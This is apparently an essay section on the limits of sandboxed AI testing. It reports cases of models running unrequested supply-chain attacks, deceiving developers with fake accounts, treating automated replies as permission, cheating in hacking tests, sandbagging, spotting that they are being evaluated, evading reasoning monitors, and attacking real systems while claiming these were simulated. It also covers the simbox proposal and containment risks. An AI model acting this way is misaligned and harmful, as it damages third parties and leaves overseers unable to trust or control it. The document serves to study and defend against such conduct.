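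OpenAI announced a broader change two weeks later, on 23 October. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline world where its most advanced models use a cached web instead of the real one. According to ETV Bharat, the agents still have browsers, programming tools and other applications, but may communicate only with approved agents. OpenAI says training and most testing don't need the live internet. The policy will last until the company believes it can allow more access without weakening safety, and it has given no date for that.

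Before it resumed training on 1 October, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to attack the new arrangement. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* says that the exercise used hundreds of billions of word fragments. A person reading full-time would need about 5,000 years to read 200 billion of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the isolation itself and in nearly all of the remaining connections. OpenAI fixed many of these flaws and sent fixes to the makers of the software, which other companies also use.

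In its summary of the results, OpenAI says that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the company's monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice. If an alarm sounds, somebody must still act on it before the agent has finished. OpenAI also says that its monitors currently catch every attempt, but accepts that more powerful models may find weaknesses it does not know about. Two days before the announcement, UNN carried a report that OpenAI's agents had twice bypassed the company's internal monitoring.

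The offline world is not completely sealed. Business Standard reports that after July OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. According to TechCentral.ie, complete isolation isn't currently feasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Some of the remaining gaps are therefore there for safety, since people can't monitor a run without receiving data from it.

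A data diode can send records out without letting anything in. It has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so the hardware cannot carry a reply. Nuclear power stations use data diodes to report readings from their control systems. A diode could carry metrics and logs, but not authentication, which requires a reply. It also would not protect people from being misled by the logs they read.

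The new policies restrict the models' access to the internet but don't limit what they know. OpenAI's models still learn from enormous amounts of human text, and the cached web adds more. The policies therefore move them from the taught and connected case to the taught and sealed one, but no closer to Cannell's agents. The restriction also applies only during training. OpenAI explains that its research settings differ from those in which customers use its models, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. Once OpenAI releases the model, customers can give it live internet access again.

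Even this partial isolation is expensive. In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its higher security standards took a lot of engineering and brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Infocom, a Greek technology site, says nobody yet knows whether saved pages and simulated sites will train a model as well as the real web. If they don't, the policy will also make OpenAI's models weaker.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in October that disconnecting the data centres from the internet would be far more disruptive. According to UNN's report of his remarks to Fortune, research teams would in effect have to move into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He was not sure the added security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced anything that drastic, and their researchers can still work from their offices, connected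 by network to the machines that run the models.

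## What tests with restricted access can establish

Even if a sandbox stays closed, its builders still have to learn something from it about the system they mean to release. Premise 6 is that behaviour inside the sandbox supports conclusions about behaviour outside it. Three different inferences fall under it:

- the system did harm inside, so it can do harm outside;
- the system could not do harm inside, so it cannot do harm outside;
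- the system chose not to do harm inside, so it will not do harm outside.

Tests can provide evidence that a system has an ability, that it lacks one, or that it chooses not to use one, and the evidence gets weaker in that order. One success is enough to prove an ability. A failure proves much less, because the system might have succeeded with more time, better tools or another approach. Restraint is even harder to interpret, because it depends on the system's reasons as well as its circumstances. For example, a system may behave well because it suspects somebody is watching.

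### When a model does harm

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested the model's security behavior in a full simulation without access to live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. The targets were outside the scope of the test, and nobody had asked for these attacks. Astra used fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

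AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the environment, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

This is good evidence that Astra can carry out such an attack from start to finish, but poor evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity. It said the test's main limitation was that the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated. If so, the model might have attacked less often than it would elsewhere, to look harmless, or more often, because it thought nobody could get hurt. AISI concluded only that it was "possible"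 the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reported that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from one simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. Both rankings may be correct, because hacking exercises and office work present different opportunities and incentives to misbehave. But if one simulation cannot predict which model will behave worse in another, neither is a reliable guide to a setting that nobody has simulated.

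Even when a model succeeds in a test, how much this shows about what it can do depends on how realistic the obstacles are. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberately adding a way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that they did this without internet access. A sealed test can therefore reveal a great deal of ability.

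But the network had no security team watching it and no recent software updates, and the testers had turned off a built-in Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation.

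### When a model fails

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it was tested on Zero Energy, a network built by AISI. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Tests of Sol alone might have seemed to support that prediction.

Whether a model fails a test depends heavily on the limits testers set. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, the model would have failed all 12 attempts, and the report would have described the network as one the model could not enter. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median of 42.6 hours over 11 completed runs, so a 40-hour limit would have made at least six of those runs failures.

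Testers try to bring out the most a system can do, which they call elicitation. Besides giving it more time, they can give it better tools, allow it more computing power, or train it on similar tasks. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing power changes how capable an agent appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and even how fast the best models seem to be improving. AISI says that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could all have improved the results of the Zero Energy test, and that the test shows the models' minimum abilities. Models also score higher on Humanity's Last Exam when they have tools.

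Removing the internet makes a test safer, but it also makes the model's full capabilities harder to elicit, because the model loses some of the help it could use. A laboratory can replace part of that help with a cached web and local copies of software tools, but it cannot supply strangers who might answer the agent's questions. A conclusion that a model cannot do a task should therefore include the conditions, such as "in forty hours, with these tools and no outside help". The conclusion no longer applies when a user with an internet connection can give the model more than the test did.

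A model might also fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If testers miss this, they can underestimate the model's dangerous abilities. AISI has run an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

An agent in a simbox could fail to cause harm only because its world contains nothing to attack. A simulated village of wooden huts, for example, has no bank computers to break into. The agent's behavior there would not show what it could do after a few years of modern education. Cannell therefore does not conclude from an agent's harmlessness in the village that it is harmless in general, and would measure a design's potential with the puzzles of a magic system.

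### When a model holds back

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, measured its effect in September 2025. They counted "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding information relevant to a task. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13 percent of tests. The rate fell to 0.4 percent after the model was trained to reason about rules against scheming before it acted.

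However, the trained models also remarked more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were in a test and more if they did not. So at least part of the improvement may have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

Agents can find out a lot about who is testing them. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put the open-source agent OpenClaw into a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

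Counting a model's remarks about tests gives only a minimum, because models don't always write down what influences them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, also reports that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI found this mostly when it had instructed the model to try. The finding still weakens Cannell's expectation that builders could see into an agent's mind, at least for systems built like today's.

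A model that knows it is being tested does not always behave well. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in simulated hacking exercises, and all five tried to cheat. Rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. The exercises had clear rules and an intended solution, so a model could easily tell that it was being scored. Recognising a test may lead a model to act honestly if the test measures honesty, but to do whatever raises its score if the test measures skill.

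### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

In several of the 2026 breaches, a model made the opposite error and acted on real systems that it took to be simulated. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) collects cases from three companies. In one, an OpenAI model attacked a real website because the fictional target of its exercise happened to have the same name. In Anthropic's cases, Claude's instructions falsely stated that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.

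Anthropic first said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. It later withdrew that explanation, at least in its simple form. Its longer assessment found that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. For example, Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for a phone number to open an email account, then for money to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

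To find out whether this stated belief mattered, researchers restarted the model from points midway through the run and changed the evidence it saw. With stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might cause real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown individual results from the run without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. In follow-up questions, Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

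An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but when the researchers reran the episode from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

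These cases show that a model may hide bad behaviour if it suspects a test, and may do real damage if it is wrongly sure that it is in one. Both problems affected Anthropic's attempt to reproduce the Mythos 5 incident. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't establish whether they would have done the same in a real one.

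Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within its limits. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage, would also have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to judge that nothing was real. Problems that emerge over long runs on a network are also hard to find in a short review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Claude Mythos Preview had a 24-hour review before wider internal use, and that its most worrying behaviour appeared only during that use.

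### How the simbox test works

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell proposes raising agents in a "simbox", where they have no idea anyone could be testing them, so that any restraint they show would be informative. The simulated worlds would resemble survival games, with magic in place of technology. The simplest could be a text adventure in which a language model describes the surroundings and the agents reply with commands. Later worlds might look like Minecraft, and eventually like reality.

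The builders would steer agents into situations where one agent's choice matters greatly to others and the agents' interests conflict. Panels of randomly chosen human judges would watch and score each agent on how closely it acted as the others would want. The builders would combine the scores and train a narrow AI to predict the judges' ratings, so they could score many more episodes than people have time to watch.

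Cannell compares alignment to a weighted sum of dot products. A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. If an agent values two outcomes at +2 and −1, and its neighbour values them at +3 and −2, the dot product is 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−2) = 8. A large positive number means the agent pushes the world in the direction its neighbour would choose, and a negative number means it pushes the other way.

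In the largest tests, one agent would eventually gain overwhelming magical power and face a final choice. It could sacrifice its own life to revive every other agent and give them lasting power, or it could leave the dead as they are and rule the world permanently at the others' expense. Cannell intends this to represent the choice a powerful AI might one day make about humanity.

The builders could then copy the losing agents out of several parallel worlds, show them what each winner had done, and let them choose a world to live in again. Cannell likens this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from economics, which measures a decision by how much it helps or harms everyone else. A winner would find it hard to fake the vote, because the voters have lived with the consequences. However, the vote would only rank the worlds, so if every winner were a tyrant, the mildest one would still come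 first.

The agents' ignorance matters because a clean run is weak evidence of kindness if a selfish agent would have produced one too. Suppose a kind agent always behaves well, a selfish agent that suspects a test behaves well 95 percent of the time, and a selfish agent that suspects nothing behaves well half the time. A clean run then gives log2(1/0.95) ≈ 0.07 bits of evidence for kindness over suspicious selfishness, and log2(1/0.5) = 1 bit over unsuspecting selfishness. Ten clean runs raise the odds of kindness about 1.7-fold in the first case and 1,024-fold in the second.

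Unawareness has another benefit. The agents never learn their scores, so they cannot learn to please the judges.

Religion could spoil a test of whether agents are kind, because an agent that expects a god to reward or punish it after death has a selfish reason to be good. It behaves much like a model that has spotted a test. Cannell considers this a bigger design problem than escape, because human societies have so often come to believe in divine judgement. He would give the agents belief systems without it, or with gods who judge them on arbitrary rules that have little to do with kindness. He takes some encouragement from Greek philosophy and Confucianism. The builders could inspect agents' minds to find out why they were kind, but he thinks this may take too many resources to do for every important decision. Agents might still suspect a maker, and the clues in an artificial world make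 that harder to rule out than he allows.

### Testing designs instead of individuals

Cannell would test designs rather than individual agents, because the agent that people eventually release will be a new one. An agent's character depends on both its design and its life, and an individual that passed the test would have spent its life in a fantasy world. He also expects agents' scores to change as they grow up, just as unselfish adults may once have been selfish children. He would therefore run many agents of each design in increasingly complex worlds and look for a trend that predicts how the design will behave at larger scales.

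A laboratory that tests many designs and picks the one with the best record may pick one that was merely lucky. Suppose it tests twenty designs, each of which betrays others in 10 percent of runs, and gives each design twenty runs. The chance that a given design completes its runs without a betrayal is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. The chance that at least one of the twenty does is about 93 percent. The laboratory would probably choose a design that had no recorded betrayals but was no better than the rest. It can guard against this by testing the chosen design again in new worlds and judging it only on the new results.

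### From the fantasy world to ours

A design that produces kind agents in a fantasy world may not produce kind agents once they have modern knowledge. The released system would know about money, computers and weapons, and it would have far more power than a simulated villager. Cannell writes that a design could be completely safe inside a proper simbox and completely unsafe if scaled up and trained on the internet. He means that the simbox contains the danger, but the same difference could let a dangerous design pass the test.

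His partial answer is that he thinks intelligent agents learn general models of whatever world they live in, so the exact physics matters little. He hopes a good design would give agents a general tendency to increase other agents' ability to reach their goals, which would not depend on particular facts about villages or cities. The magic would also include counterparts to doomsday weapons and other modern technologies, so agents would face some of the same temptations.

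In *Blog post review*, Peter McCluskey is fairly confident that researchers could keep agents inside a simbox if that were their top priority. He worries more about realism, because a simulation good enough to test alignment may need more computing power than anyone can afford. He writes that a small village might be enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but only a larger society would show how an agent treats people outside its own group. An agent in a world with few resources might also appear less ambitious than it would be in ours.

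If the builders instead make the world look vast, an ambitious agent might try to build a planet-sized computer, which the simulation could not support. McCluskey guesses that the simulation would shut down at that point. The builders would learn that the agent was ambitious, but not what it meant to do with the computer.

He estimates a less than 1 percent chance that something about the simbox prevents runaway self-improvement that then happens outside it. An estimate that low makes sense only if runaway self-improvement is very unlikely anywhere, because an agent that has never heard of software cannot rewrite its own but might do so after studying programming.

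At the end of the review, a reader raises a more basic objection. The test is useful only if the other agents in the simulation are intelligent and humanlike, and the reader doubts that anyone could make them so without copying human minds into computers. Cannell's agents would at least interact with one another, and they may be intelligent enough. But then the judges would be measuring kindness between AIs of similar design that grew up in the same culture. People would seem very different to such an agent because they would be slow, numerous and unfamiliar, and would be asking it for favours. McCluskey's concern about outsiders applies strongly here, because all humans would be outsiders to a released agent.

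McCluskey also expects an agent with human-style altruism to have a human-style wish to look good. It might then persuade people that it had served them well in cases they could not check. His example is copying a person's mind into a computer, where a poor copy might seem fine from the outside.

A laboratory could reduce these doubts by teaching the chosen design about the modern world in stages and testing it at each stage. Each stage would make the test more like the real situation, but the teaching would also bring back evaluation awareness, since an agent that has read the modern internet will have read about AI tests, and perhaps about simboxes.

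### What 300 clean runs prove

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures. If a model fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. So 300 clean runs show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. For *n* clean runs, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/*n*.

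A 1 percent failure rate can still produce many failures when many copies run at once. If the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform each did one such task, 300 would fail at that rate.

| Test record | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures among 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 300 clean runs | 1% | About 300 |
| 3,000 clean runs | 0.1% | About 30 |
| 90,000 clean runs | 0.003% | About 1 |
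| 300 clean runs, 270 of them recognised as tests | 9.5% | About 2,850 |

The last row assumes that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so the testers can learn only from the 30 runs in which it doesn't recognise one.

The real failure rate may be far below the limit, and 300 clean runs are consistent with a model that never fails. The harm from 300 failures would also depend on what the agents did. Sending a form that should have stayed a draft is a nuisance, but joining a group of agents that is breaking into other companies could be a disaster. The calculation also treats failures as independent, but agents that exchange messages can fail together, as hundreds did in the attack on Hugging Face.

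Anthropic's first review of its hacking tests found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, according to Willison, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would have had only a 1.3 percent chance of including a breach. Most of the 141,006 runs probably offered no similar opportunity, so the rate in runs that did was presumably much higher. Ordinary statistics cannot correct for a dangerous situation that the test leaves out. For example, a million clean runs of exercises that have a proper solution are little evidence of how an AI would behave in an exercise that has none.

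### Whether the test itself is safe

James Babcock and colleagues raised an earlier objection in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). They expected careful developers to test an AGI extensively before using it, but warned that testing a system at or above human level might not be safe. Some natural kinds of goals would give the system an incentive to tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet, or talk its operators into doing something dangerous. The paper surveys what a container would need for people to test a system whose motives and abilities they do not know, rather than arguing against testing.

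The breaches of 2026 support much of the warning, since they happened mostly during tests of dangerous abilities. Testers had to let a model try to attack a network to learn whether it could.

Testers can lower the risk by limiting the system. One commenter on the *Blog post review* hoped that researchers could cap a model's abilities and how fast it learns, so that it stays within the testing environment. This is probably easier than building a perfect sandbox, but the tests would only measure a weaker model. To learn about the full model, the testers would later have to loosen the caps, which would bring back the risk.

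Ignorance limits an agent differently, because it removes the incentives that Babcock and colleagues listed without necessarily making the agent less clever. An agent that has never conceived of a test has no reason to tamper with one. In this respect, Cannell's early tests are much safer than the tests companies ran in 2026. A final test of the chosen design, after it has learned what modern people know, would not have this advantage.
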